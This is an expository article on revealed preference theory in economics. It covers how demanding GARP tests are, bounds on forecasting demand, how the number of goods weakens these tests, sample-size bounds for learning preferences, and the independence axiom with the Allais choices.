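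Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, makes a compromise in which the consumer allocates only part of the money at random. If $w$ is the observed share of spending on a good and $w^U$ a random share, the simulated share is

$$(1-\lambda)w + \lambda w^U.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives Bronars's test, and smaller values show whether the test could detect a slightly careless consumer with the given budgets. There is no agreed value of $\lambda$, so the analyst must decide how much carelessness counts. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly and accept approximate rationality only if the data reject that hypothesis.

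### Pass rates and predictive success

Bronars's calculation can also be used to measure how much GARP rules out. In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten defined the area of a theory as the share of feasible outcomes that it allows. GARP's area is the share of all possible lists of choices that satisfy it, which is 1 minus Bronars's power, or 8/9 for the two budgets above. A related method measures how closely a fitted model can approximate many kinds of data.

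Selten's measure of predictive success is the pass rate minus the area. A theory that permits everything has a pass rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero. In the money-sharing experiment, 91% of subjects passed and the area was 25%, which gives a score of 0.66. In the gambling experiment, 56% passed and the area was 9%, which gives 0.47. The gambling test was harder, which partly explains its lower pass rate, but GARP still does less well there after allowing for that.

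In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied this measure to household spending, using a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They write that a high pass rate could be a triumph for the theory or "a warning that these conditions are so undemanding that almost anything goes". They concluded that the measure can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs. For example, if 95% of households pass but 93% of random shoppers would pass too, the score is only 0.02. By this standard, GARP has usually had limited success in both experiments and household data.

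### Choosing where budgets cross

An analyst using survey data cannot control what households can afford, but the survey includes households with different amounts to spend in the same year. In *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005) found a way to use this variation. The article appeared in *Econometrica* in 2008, but the estimates below come from the 2005 version.

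The method relies on Engel curves, which show how purchases change with total spending at fixed prices. Suppose the new prices are (1, 1) and the shopper has 12 to spend. The two purchases in the earlier example, (6, 2) and (2, 6), excluded nothing here because both were too cheap. Now suppose a survey shows that similar shoppers with 16 to spend buy (8, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 8) at prices (2, 1). Both bundles cost 12 at the new prices. As before, more than 8 loaves would contradict the first bundle and fewer than 4 would contradict the second. The forecast is now 4 to 8 loaves, a third of the budget line.

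Homotheticity served a similar purpose earlier by assuming that purchases grow in proportion to spending, but Blundell and colleagues estimate this growth from the survey. For each year of data, they find the level of spending at which that year's typical bundle would cost exactly the new budget, and use this bundle in the forecast. They prove that no other choice of points on the same Engel curves gives tighter bounds, provided that each budget leads to a single choice and that people never buy less of a good when they have more to spend. However, the forecast describes only a typical household with a given budget, and it assumes that richer and poorer households behave much as the same household would with more or less money.

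Blundell and colleagues used the same British survey, years and three spending categories that Adams later used. Their sample was 40,731 couples with children and a car, with between 1,421 and 1,906 couples in each year. They varied the price of food in 41 steps, from 10% below a central value to 10% above it, while holding the other two prices fixed, and calculated bounds on demand at each step.

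The bounds were tight where the survey years had produced many similar price combinations, but they widened quickly outside the range of observed prices. If food rose by more than 5%, the bounds did not exclude households buying no food. Ruling that out requires knowledge from outside the choice data, namely that a family would not stop eating because food prices rose by 6%.

Even within the range of past prices, the forecasts were less precise than "tight" may suggest. One example is the forecast for a 1% cut in the relative price of food from its 1985 level. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price.

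| Household's place in the distribution of total spending | Permitted elasticity of food demand | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0 to −1.02 | −0.51 |
| 75th percentile | 0 to −3.05 | −1.52 |

At the 25th percentile, the amount of food bought could stay the same or rise by up to about 1%. At the 75th, it could rise by as much as 3%, so the household's spending on food could fall by up to 1% or rise by up to about 2%. A finance ministry could not tell from these bounds whether a tax cut on food would raise or lower these households' food bills. At the median, the midpoint was −1.01. The bounds are wider for richer households because the Engel curves for different years spread apart as spending rises.

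Blundell and colleagues prove that an additional year of data narrows the forecast only if its budget cuts through the bundles that are still permitted. It can exclude a lot even when its prices are quite different from the new ones, whereas a year with very close prices can add nothing.

Data from older years may also reflect different tastes. No single set of preferences fitted the whole period from 1975. To restore consistency, Blundell and colleagues had to raise the estimated food purchases by about 15% at the start, then by less each year until 1980, when the estimates needed almost no correction. Random errors would be unlikely to shrink so steadily, so they interpret the pattern as a shift in tastes away from food. The data from 1980 onwards passed a statistical test of consistency. Dropping the earlier years widened the bounds in places but made little difference for most food prices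 within 2.5% of the central value.

### More goods, weaker restrictions

Blundell and colleagues used three goods, whereas a supermarket sells thousands. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the test tends to become easier to pass as the number of goods grows. A perfect record is therefore less impressive with more goods, even though we might expect people to be inconsistent more often when they have more goods to weigh against each other.

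They begin with two crossing budget lines for two goods. A violation requires a choice from the offending stretch of each line, and such pairs make up 9/49 of all possible pairs, which leaves an area of 40/49, or about 0.82. With a third good, the lines become triangles and the stretches become patches. The patches take up a smaller share of the possible choices, so the area rises to about 0.95.

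The reason is easier to see in a shop with an even number of goods. On the first trip, half of them cost 1 and the other half cost 2. On the second trip, the prices are swapped. The shopper has 10 to spend each time. With two goods, this is the familiar pair of budgets. The shopper can afford the first bundle on the second trip only if at least two thirds of the money spent on it went on goods that were expensive on the first trip and cheap on the second. For GARP to fail, at least two thirds of the money spent on the second bundle must also have gone on goods that were cheap on the first trip and expensive on the second.

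| Number of goods | Chance that a random shopper spends two thirds or more on the expensive half | Random shoppers who satisfy GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 99.6% |

With many goods, random spending nearly always splits fairly evenly between the two halves, much as many coin flips nearly always give about half heads. The lopsided purchases that a violation requires therefore become rare.

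Crawford and Tian prove a general version. Let $A_K$ be the area with $K$ goods, and let $C$ be the number of cycles that could form among a fixed number of purchases. Then there is a positive constant $c$, which depends on the prices, such that

$$A_K \ge 1 - C e^{-cK}.$$

As the number of goods grows, the area approaches 1 exponentially fast.

The proof uses prices relative to total spending. For each step of a possible cycle, it divides each good's price when the first bundle was chosen by its price when the second was chosen. For a single good, these ratios multiply to 1 around the cycle, because the cycle returns to the prices where it began. But if the ratios vary from good to good, their averages across goods multiply to more than 1, so at least one step has an average above 1. For the cycle to occur, the second bundle in that step must have been affordable at the first bundle's prices,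 even though those prices were higher on average. That is possible only if the agent spent unusually heavily on goods that were relatively cheap at the first bundle's prices, and with many goods random spending seldom has such a pattern. Because a cycle needs every one of its steps, one improbable step makes the whole cycle improbable.

The theorem needs two assumptions about prices. First, price ratios must stay within fixed limits as the number of goods grows, so that no single good can dominate the calculation. Second, differences in relative prices must persist, which means that in every possible cycle the largest average ratio stays above 1 by some fixed margin. The second assumption fails, for example, if the two-good shop keeps adding goods that cost the same on both trips. Money spent on these goods doesn't affect whether one bundle is affordable at the other prices. The comparison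 still depends on how the rest is divided between bread and milk, so the area stays at 8/9 however many goods the shop adds. Even when both assumptions hold, a particular extra good need not raise the area, because the theorem describes a limit.

Crawford and Tian give a second proof through the Afriat inequalities. With many goods, the cost of a random bundle at another trip's prices is almost always close to its average. The inequalities for these average costs have a solution with some slack, so the same solution works for the random bundles.

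The formula alone guarantees very little for realistic numbers of goods. For the shop above with 20 goods, the constants in the first proof guarantee an area of only 13%, while the true figure is 99.6%. The shop would need 432 goods for the guarantee to reach 95%. The practical case therefore depends on simulations.

For these, Crawford and Tian matched the spread of prices to grocery data from 2,100 households around Denver between 1993 and 1995. With 10 purchases, the area passed 0.9 at 9 goods and 0.95 at 11. With 20 purchases, it passed these levels at only 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 purchases, it reached 0.95 by 20 goods. Budgets crossed more often when relative prices varied less. With 25 purchases, halving the spread of prices raised the number of goods needed to pass 0.9 from 14 to 42.

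These figures describe shoppers who choose uniformly at random, so the objection to Bronars's test applies here too, perhaps more strongly. A shopper who chooses uniformly among many goods spreads money thinly over nearly all of them, while real shoppers buy only a small share of what a shop sells. Still, Andreoni and colleagues cite work by Echenique, Lee and Shum that found frequent but inexpensive violations of WARP in real supermarket data. A violation among many goods is still evidence against the theory, but passing the test is little evidence for it.

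### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to assume that preferences are separable, meaning that the consumer ranks bundles within each group of goods, such as food or clothing, regardless of what is in the other groups. The purchases within each group then have to pass their own test, which involves fewer goods. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, Crawford and Tian find an area of 0.9996 without this assumption. Assuming separability lowers the area to at most 0.73 with three groups of eight goods, and to at most 0.07 with six groups of four. Under the stronger assumption that the groups' utilities add up, the area is 0.66 with three groups and 0.005 with six.

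The improvement is large, but most of the restriction now comes from the assumption, as with homotheticity. For example, if the consumer's taste for wine depends on what is for dinner, a forecast that puts wine and food in separate groups may exclude the real choice.

Experimenters can instead choose budgets more carefully. A design by Choi and colleagues, which leaves out the smaller budgets, had an area of 0.60 with 20 goods and 25 purchases. The grocery-like prices gave an area of 0.99, also with 20 goods.

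Blundell and colleagues developed an adaptive design to maximise the chance of finding a violation along a given sequence of prices. It sets each new budget so that the previous bundle is exactly affordable. Surprisingly, in Crawford and Tian's simulations with 20 purchases and 10 goods, this design ruled out less than budgets drawn without any such adjustment, with an area of 0.97 against 0.77. If one relative price is extreme, making the old bundle exactly affordable can push the next budget so far in or out that it seldom crosses the others. The design works better where prices vary moderately, so this result does not undermine the bounds for three broad categories of British spending.

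### From area to forecasts

The area describes whole lists of choices, whereas a forecaster has already seen part of the list. The two are closely connected. Fix a sequence of budgets, let $A_n$ be the share of all possible choices on the first $n$ that satisfy GARP, and let $A_{n+1}$ be the share when the next budget is included. Averaged over all consistent histories of $n$ choices, the forecast set covers a fraction

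$$\frac{A_{n+1}}{A_n}$$

of the next budget. The numerator counts consistent histories together with a permitted next choice, and the denominator counts the histories alone.

With one past purchase and the same two budgets as before, this gives 8/9. In two thirds of cases, the old bundle is too expensive at the new prices, and the forecast excludes nothing. In the other third, it excludes a third of the new budget line, as it did for the shopper who bought 4 loaves and 2 bottles before the prices swapped.

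Because $A_n$ cannot exceed 1, the average forecast set is at least as large as $A_{n+1}$. Crawford and Tian's grocery-like simulation with 20 purchases and 20 goods had an area of about 0.99. A forecaster who had seen 19 consistent purchases on such budgets could therefore rule out, on average, at most about 1% of the possible choices for the twentieth.

This is an average over random histories, and a particular history can restrict the next purchase more than the average suggests. For example, when prices vary a lot, a household that always spends heavily on whichever goods are expensive at the time buys bundles that are often affordable later, so its past purchases would restrict the next one more. The forecaster can't tell this from the pass rate alone, but can check it by calculating the forecast set directly.

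### Choices between pairs

In many experiments, including most on language models, subjects choose between two options instead of making purchases from a budget. Crawford and Tian's theorem does not apply directly to these experiments, because it depends on linear budgets, prices and random divisions of money. If an agent compares every pair of options, adding options makes its choices much less likely to be consistent by chance.

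Five options form 10 pairs, and an agent who is never indifferent can choose from these pairs in 1,024 ways. Only 120 of these correspond to a ranking, so random choices are transitive 12% of the time. With 10 options and 45 pairs, the chance is about one in ten million. Consistent choices can also give precise forecasts. If an agent has a strict ranking of 10 options and the analyst withholds one of the 45 comparisons, the analyst can deduce the answer unless the two options are adjacent in the ranking. Only nine pairs are adjacent. For the other 36, a third option ranks between the two, so the answer follows by transitivity.

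A set of comparisons that never forms a loop is the equivalent of budgets that do not cross. If 10 comparisons cover 20 options, with each option used once, every possible set of answers is transitive, and none can be used to forecast the choice from any other pair. Adding options while the number of comparisons stays fixed therefore causes the same weakness as adding goods while the number of purchases stays fixed, though the mechanism is different.

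Evidence from real choices is more encouraging than the grocery simulations. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* examines choices that 102 students made from menus of payment plans, and grocery purchases that 1,193 single-person households made over 10 years. Two methods of inferring what is best for people from their choices usually left little doubt about the best option. But the paper measures how precisely choices identify the best option in a set, which is a different task from forecasting a purchase at new prices.

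The number of dimensions matters again when the forecaster has to predict choices involving options that the agent has never compared. Transitivity alone cannot place such an option in the ranking. If the options have measurable attributes and more of each is better, the forecaster can predict that the agent will choose an option with more of everything. When two options have two unrelated attributes, one has more of both in half of all pairs. With ten attributes, one has more of all ten in one pair out of 512. For the other pairs, the forecaster needs a further assumption about how the agent trades one attribute against another.

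## From 2006: How many choices it takes to learn a preference

When past purchases leave many choices on a new budget line possible, a forecaster can collect more data. In the 1970s, economists worked out when the preferences that fit the data would narrow to one as data accumulated. From 2006, researchers used tools from machine learning to ask how many purchases a good forecast needs.

### Unlimited data

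Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, started from a complete demand function, as Samuelson and Houthakker had, and asked whether only one preference could produce it. He showed that this is not always the case with an example of two different preferences, both well behaved by the usual standards, that lead to the same purchase at every combination of prices and spending. They rank some pair of bundles, x and y, in opposite orders, so even someone who had seen every possible purchase could not tell whether the consumer would pick x or y.

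One way to rule out such cases is to limit how abruptly purchases respond to income. Demand is income-Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that, at any prices $p$ and any two levels of spending $I$ and $I'$,

$$\|x(p, I) - x(p, I')\| \le L\,|I - I'|.$$

One more unit of spending then never moves the chosen bundle by more than $L$.

To see why this helps, suppose the price of bread rises gradually, and let $m(p)$ be the spending that keeps the consumer as well off at price $p$. A tiny price rise increases this spending by the rise times the number of loaves bought, so $m'(p) = b(p, m(p))$, where $b$ is the number of loaves. Solving this equation traces out an indifference curve. If $b$ is income-Lipschitz, there is one solution from each starting point. Otherwise there can be several, and therefore several indifference curves that fit the same purchases. For instance, the equation $m' =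 2\sqrt{m}$ with $m(0) = 0$ has the solutions $m = 0$ and $m = p^2$.

Mas-Colell turned to finite but growing data in 1978. He assumed that the observed budgets become dense, so that some observed budget eventually lies arbitrarily close to any given budget. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) summarises his result that, if demand is income-Lipschitz and meets a further condition at the boundary, any sequence of preferences that rationalises the growing data converges to the consumer's own. Two forecasters who chose different utility functions at every stage would therefore end up agreeing.

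Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, prove that if a consumer with smooth preferences strictly prefers x to y, a chain of revealed preferences from x to y will appear after finitely many purchases, although some pairs of bundles remain unranked after any fixed number. For any margin of error and any closed, bounded range of prices within the observed region, a finite number of purchases also brings every forecast within that margin. The forecaster can tell when the data are sufficient by calculating the width of each forecast set, but cannot know in advance how many purchases that will take.

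The forecaster may not need individual purchases. Kübler and colleagues show that if people's incomes vary in the right way, total purchases eventually reveal each person's preferences. Their counterexample has two people with the same homothetic preferences, whose incomes never come near zero. Replacing one with someone who shops as if they already had a loaf of bread, and the other with someone who shops as if they owed a loaf, leaves total purchases unchanged at all the observed prices and incomes because the two changes cancel out.

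### Learning from a sample

A retailer with 200 receipts needs to know how accurately it can predict other purchases from them. Computer scientists study this kind of question with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

Suppose an unknown distribution $P$ generates budgets independently. The forecaster sees $m$ of them and the agent's choice from each, then produces a rule for predicting choices. The rule's error is the probability that it is wrong about a new budget from $P$. When the rule predicts quantities, its error is usually the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles. A class of possible demand functions is PAC learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a sample size $m$ that keeps the error at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The same $m$ must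 work for every $P$ and every function in the class. The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample, and the $\varepsilon$ allows for budgets too rare to have appeared in it.

Rankings illustrate how such a sample size is derived. Suppose an agent with a strict ranking of 10 options answers randomly drawn comparisons, and the forecaster adopts any ranking that fits the answers. A ranking that is wrong on more than 5% of draws fits all $m$ answers with probability at most $0.95^m$. There are 3,628,800 rankings, so the chance that any such ranking fits them all is at most $3{,}628{,}800 \times 0.95^m$, which falls below 5% at $m = 353$. This is no help with 10 options, because the forecaster could ask about all 45 pairs. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, and about 115,000 random comparisons are enough for the same guarantee.

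Counting does not work for infinite classes, such as all utility functions, so the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, matters instead. It is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. On such a set, the answers to some cases do not restrict the answers to the rest. The VC dimension for rankings of 10 options is 9. Comparisons of one option with each of the other nine can come out in all 512 ways, but any ten different pairs contain a loop, and transitivity rules out answers that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the VC dimension is finite, a finite sample is enough to learn the class. If it is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution.

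Demand functions give quantities, so they need a different measure, the fat-shattering dimension. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, describe it as the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. Roughly, it is the largest number of budgets at which functions in a class can lie clearly above or below some level in every combination.

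### Why consistency is not enough

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra applied this framework to demand in *Learning from Revealed Preference* (2006). They proved that the class of all demand functions derived from increasing, concave utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. So no method can guarantee useful predictions from a finite sample for every distribution of budgets, even with unlimited computing power.

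Parallel budget lines show the problem. Suppose bread and milk both cost 1, and a shopper spends between 8 and 9 on each trip, buying either 7 loaves or 1 loaf and spending the rest on milk. These budget lines never cross, so GARP permits any pattern of 7s and 1s. Any number of spending levels can fit between 8 and 9. If a million levels are equally likely, a forecaster who has seen a thousand trips will almost always face a new level next, and either choice will be consistent with the data.

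Afriat's theorem does not help here. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, point out that Afriat's concave, piecewise linear functions can fit any data that an increasing utility function can, so learning from that smaller class is just as hopeless. His method also builds a function with about as many pieces as there are purchases, which tends to overfit.

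Beigman and Vohra solve this by assuming the income-Lipschitz condition with a known $L$. Suppose one more unit of spending can change the number of loaves by at most 10. Spending must then change by at least 0.6 to switch between 7 loaves and 1, so at most two spending levels between 8 and 9 can have independent answers. Under this condition, the sample size needed grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

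Polynomial growth can still be very fast. In their 2026 paper, Gauthier and colleagues give a bound for $\ell$ goods when purchases are Lipschitz in prices as well as in spending:

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln^2\!\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\ell+1} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

The $O$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the error multiplies the main term by $2^{\ell+3}$, which is 64 for three goods and 8,192 for ten. The forecaster also has to know $L$, which Gauthier and colleagues concede may be hard to determine in practice.

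The theorem also gives a way to measure the power of a GARP test without Bronars's random shopper. With enough purchases, every function in the Lipschitz class that fits the data must be close to the consumer's real demand function. If the real function is far from every rational one, so are all the functions that fit, and the test will very probably reject. The number of purchases therefore limits how irrational a consumer who passes is likely to be.

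Gauthier and colleagues (2022) use similar reasoning to check assumptions such as homotheticity and separability. The analyst fits a demand function, measures how far it departs from the assumption, and rejects the assumption only if the departure is too large for fitting error to explain. This test can occasionally give the wrong answer, unlike an exact revealed preference test. But exact tests of weak separability are NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as the data grow, while the approximate test runs in polynomial time.

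### Linear utility

A narrower class of utility functions can be learned from fewer purchases. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider an agent who can buy up to one unit of each good and whose utility is linear, so each good has a fixed value per unit. This agent first buys the good with the highest ratio of value to price, then the next highest, until the money runs out.

Each purchase therefore limits the relative values of goods. If bread costs twice as much as milk and the agent buys more bread than milk, a loaf must be worth at least two bottles. If the agent buys more milk when bread costs three times as much, a loaf is worth at most three. The forecaster then knows which the agent will favour unless the new price ratio is between 2 and 3. More purchases narrow this gap until new prices seldom fall inside it. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps such limits for every pair of goods, and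 with $d$ goods it needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{d^2 \ln(d^2/\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

purchases, where $\delta$ is both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure.

Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the dependence on the number of goods from roughly $d^2$ to $d$. Their method gives every bundle a score based on $d$ values, one for each good, and looks for values that put each observed purchase ahead of its alternatives by a clear margin. This is a version of the support vector machine, a standard tool for classification. A small subset of the purchases, about $d$ of them, is enough to describe the resulting rule, which is why the sample need not grow with the number of pairs. They prove an upper and a lower bound:

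$$O\!\left(\frac{d \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Omega\!\left(\frac{(d - 1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The $\Omega$ means that no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. The table sets the hidden constants to 1 and uses the same value for the error and the chance of failure.

| Goods | Error and chance of failure | Zadimoghaddam and Roth | Balcan and colleagues, upper bound | Balcan and colleagues, lower bound |
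|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 15,200 | 660 | 240 |
| 10 | 1% | 92,100 | 5,070 | 1,360 |
| 100 | 5% | 2,440,000 | 6,050 | 2,040 |

A retailer could not use these figures as sample sizes, because the real constants may be much larger or smaller than 1. How fast the bounds grow is more informative. Going from 10 goods to 100 multiplies the older bound by about 160 and the newer one by about 9.

Some classes of utility functions are even easier to learn. An agent with Leontief utility always wants goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe, so a constant number of purchases is enough to learn its preferences, however many goods there are.

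Real agents may not fit any of these classes. Balcan and colleagues' approach also covers an agent who follows a linear utility function on all but a fraction $\eta$ of budgets, but the error bound is then $\eta + \varepsilon$. If $\eta$ is 20%, more data can bring the bound close to 20% but not below it. A broader class might lower $\eta$ but would need a larger sample.

A forecaster who can also set the prices can learn a linear utility function exactly. Balcan and colleagues show that $O(nd)$ well-chosen budgets are enough when each value takes $n$ bits to write down.

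### Learning from pairs

Experimenters often offer two options at a time. Choices from pairs are closely related to choices from budgets if budgets can have any shape. Forges and Minelli point out that an experimenter can turn a pair of bundles, y and z, into a budget by offering every bundle that is no larger than y or no larger than z. An agent who prefers more will have no reason to take anything except y or z.

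Chambers and colleagues study when choices between pairs of options reveal a whole preference. An experimenter, Alice, repeatedly offers a subject, Bob, two options, and he must choose one. The options she uses become dense in the set of all options, and she eventually asks about every pair of the options she uses. But if Bob picks x over y, Alice learns only that he likes x at least as much as y, because he may have been indifferent.

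The main condition that overcomes this problem is local strictness. Whenever Bob likes x at least as much as y, there must be options x' and y', arbitrarily close to x and y, such that he strictly prefers x' to y'. This rules out indifference among all options, or among all options in some region. If two locally strict preferences differ, Alice must eventually offer a pair on which they disagree, and Bob's choice from that pair can distinguish them.

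Local strictness is still not enough if Alice considers too many preferences. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, which could be shares of a cake, and Bob always prefers more. Alice never offers him a share of zero, and suppose the smallest share she has offered so far is 1%. All his choices fit a utility function that starts at 1 for a share of zero, falls to 0 at 1%, and then rises steadily to 1 for the whole cake. But this function ranks getting nothing as equal to getting the whole cake. When Alice offers smaller shares, she can move the low point closer to zero and fit the data again. The fitted preferences converge, but in the limit getting nothing is tied with every other share, even though Bob likes it least.

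Each preference in this sequence is locally strict, but the limit is not. Chambers and colleagues therefore require the class of preferences to be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences. The preferences Alice picks to fit Bob's choices then converge to the same one, however she picks them.

Monotonicity is often enough to meet both requirements. If Alice assumes that Bob strictly prefers more cake, she rules out the functions with a dip. For bundles of goods, she can assume that he strictly prefers a bundle with more of everything. She also has to weaken transitivity slightly, because transitive preferences can have a limit that is not transitive. In the cake example, the limit ranks having no cake equal to having half a cake and equal to having a whole one, but ranks the whole cake above the half. If Bob's actual preference is transitive, the estimates still converge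 to it under this weaker condition.

Bob may also make mistakes. In this case, Chambers and colleagues draw the pairs at random and assume only that he is more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other. Alice picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Chambers and colleagues call this method the Kemeny-minimizing estimator. If Bob faces each pair from three options ten times, and chooses a over b 8 times, b over c 7 times and c over a 6 times, the majorities form a cycle. The ranking a, b, c contradicts 11 of the 30 choices, and every other ranking contradicts at least 13, so Alice picks a, b, c. She does not need to know how often Bob makes mistakes or which comparisons he finds hard.

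Under local strictness and the other conditions, this estimate converges to Bob's preference. If the class also has finite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique have shown for expected utility, the number of choices needed has a bound proportional to $1/r^2$, where $r$ measures how much better Bob's own preference fits his choices, on average, than any preference more than a given distance away. Suppose the closest of those other preferences disagrees with Bob's on 10% of pairs. If he follows his own preference 90% of the time on these pairs, it fits 8 percentage points more of his choices than the other does. If he follows it only 60% of the time there, the advantage falls to 2 points, and the bound becomes 16 times as large.

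### Rankings and utility functions

Any utility function that ranks a set of options correctly is enough to predict choices among them. A forecaster may want the function itself to predict other choices. Suppose one person has utility $\sqrt{x}$ for a sum $x$ and another has utility $x$. Both prefer more money to less, so they rank all certain sums identically. But if both maximise expected utility, they choose differently between 40 for sure and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The first takes the 40, because $\sqrt{40}$ is about 6.3 and the gamble's expected utility is only 5. The second takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 50 and that of the sure sum is 40.

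Choices between gambles can reveal this difference, but Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that recovering a ranking of gambles does not automatically recover the utility function. For example, dividing the correct utility function by the number of observations gives the correct ranking at every stage, but the result converges to zero everywhere, which represents universal indifference. Fixing the scale would prevent this, but they argue that even when theory allows only one utility function for each preference, functions that fit more and more data can converge to the wrong one.

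Their solution again uses monotonicity. They consider options whose payout depends on what happens, such as 50 if it rains and 20 if it does not, and assume that people prefer an option that pays more in every case. For several standard theories, data that recover the preference then also recover the parts of its utility function. For someone who maximises expected utility, these parts are the utility of money and the probabilities the person assigns to events such as rain.

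### Choices from a different distribution

Without further assumptions, convergence is guaranteed only if the observed options or budgets come close to every one the forecaster cares about. A strong assumption about preferences can replace some of this data. Chambers and colleagues note that if Bob maximises expected utility, his choices within a small region of lotteries can determine his choices among all lotteries over the same prizes. Forecasts outside that region are then only as reliable as the assumption of expected utility.

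The PAC bounds depend on the distribution that produced the sample. If a new distribution makes no set of budgets more than $k$ times as likely as before, an error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to at most $k\varepsilon$. With $k = 10$, an error of 5% could become 50%. If the new distribution includes budgets that the old one never produced, the theorems give no guarantee for those budgets.

This can happen even when the forecaster has chosen the right class of utility functions. Suppose an agent with linear utility values a loaf of bread at five bottles of milk, and a loaf has always cost between 1 and 1.5 times as much as a bottle, so the agent always buys bread first. A forecaster who estimates that a loaf is worth two bottles will predict every held-out choice correctly, however many there are. If a loaf then rises to three times the price of a bottle, the forecaster will wrongly predict every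 time that the agent buys milk first.

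## From 2015: What the independence axiom adds to prediction

A forecaster who has seen choices from only part of the range of options needs an assumption that also holds for the rest. For risky options, economists usually assume the independence axiom. From 2015, they developed new ways to test it on the kind of budget data they use to test GARP.

### One number for three prizes

A lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each. The independence axiom is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which is preferred. If $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", then for any lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$ and any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

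$$L \succsim M \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \lambda L + (1-\lambda)N \succsim \lambda M + (1-\lambda)N.$$

Suppose an agent chooses between $L$ and $M$ before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets what it chose, and if it lands tails, the agent gets $N$ regardless. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so an agent who prefers $L$ to $M$ should still choose $L$.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive and continuous and also satisfy independence, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

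Take three prizes: 5 million, 1 million and nothing. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so let 5 million have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. Let $q$ be the probability at which the agent is indifferent between 1 million for certain and a $q$ chance of 5 million. By independence, the agent is just as happy if we replace any chance of 1 million in a lottery with a chance of 5 million that is $q$ times as large. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of winning 5 million:

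$$U = p_5 + q\,p_1,$$

where $p_5$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of 5 million and 1 million. If $q$ is 0.8, a 70% chance of 1 million is as good as a 56% chance of 5 million, so the agent picks it over a 50% chance of 5 million. One indifference probability settles the ranking of every lottery over the three prizes. With $n$ prizes, each one between the best and the worst needs its own number, so $n - 2$ numbers are enough.

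Choices seldom reveal an exact indifference, but they put limits on $q$. Suppose the agent chooses 1 million for certain over a 70% chance of 5 million, but chooses a 90% chance of 5 million over the certain million. Then $q$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. The forecaster can deduce that the agent would choose an 80% chance of 1 million over a 50% chance of 5 million, because an 80% chance of 1 million is worth at least a 56% chance of 5 million. A 60% chance of 1 million is worth between a 42% and a 54% chance of 5 million, so the forecaster can't yet tell whether the agent would prefer it to a 50% chance of 5 million. Five more well-chosen questions would narrow the range of $q$ to less than 0.01.

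*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) uses a triangle to show how much of this depends on independence. Each lottery is a point, with the probability of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and that of the best prize on the vertical. Completeness, transitivity and continuity give indifference curves that do not cross. The curves slope upwards if the agent also respects dominance, which means that moving probability from worse prizes to better ones always makes a lottery more preferred. Independence makes the curves parallel straight lines, so only their slope is unknown. In the example the slope is $q/(1-q)$, or 4 if $q$ is 0.8.

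Without independence, the indifference curves can bend, and their slope can vary across the triangle. A consistent agent may rank lotteries by any continuous function that respects dominance. Knowing $q$ then gives only two points on one curve, so the agent could prefer either a 70% chance of 1 million or a 50% chance of 5 million.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence. It consists of two choices.

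| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million for certain | 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing |

Under expected utility, the agent takes the certain million if $q > 0.10 + 0.89q$, which simplifies to $0.11q > 0.10$. That is also the condition for preferring an 11% chance of 1 million to a 10% chance of 5 million. A forecaster who sees the agent take the certain million can therefore predict the other choice without knowing $q$. The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options in each choice share, which is 1 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2.

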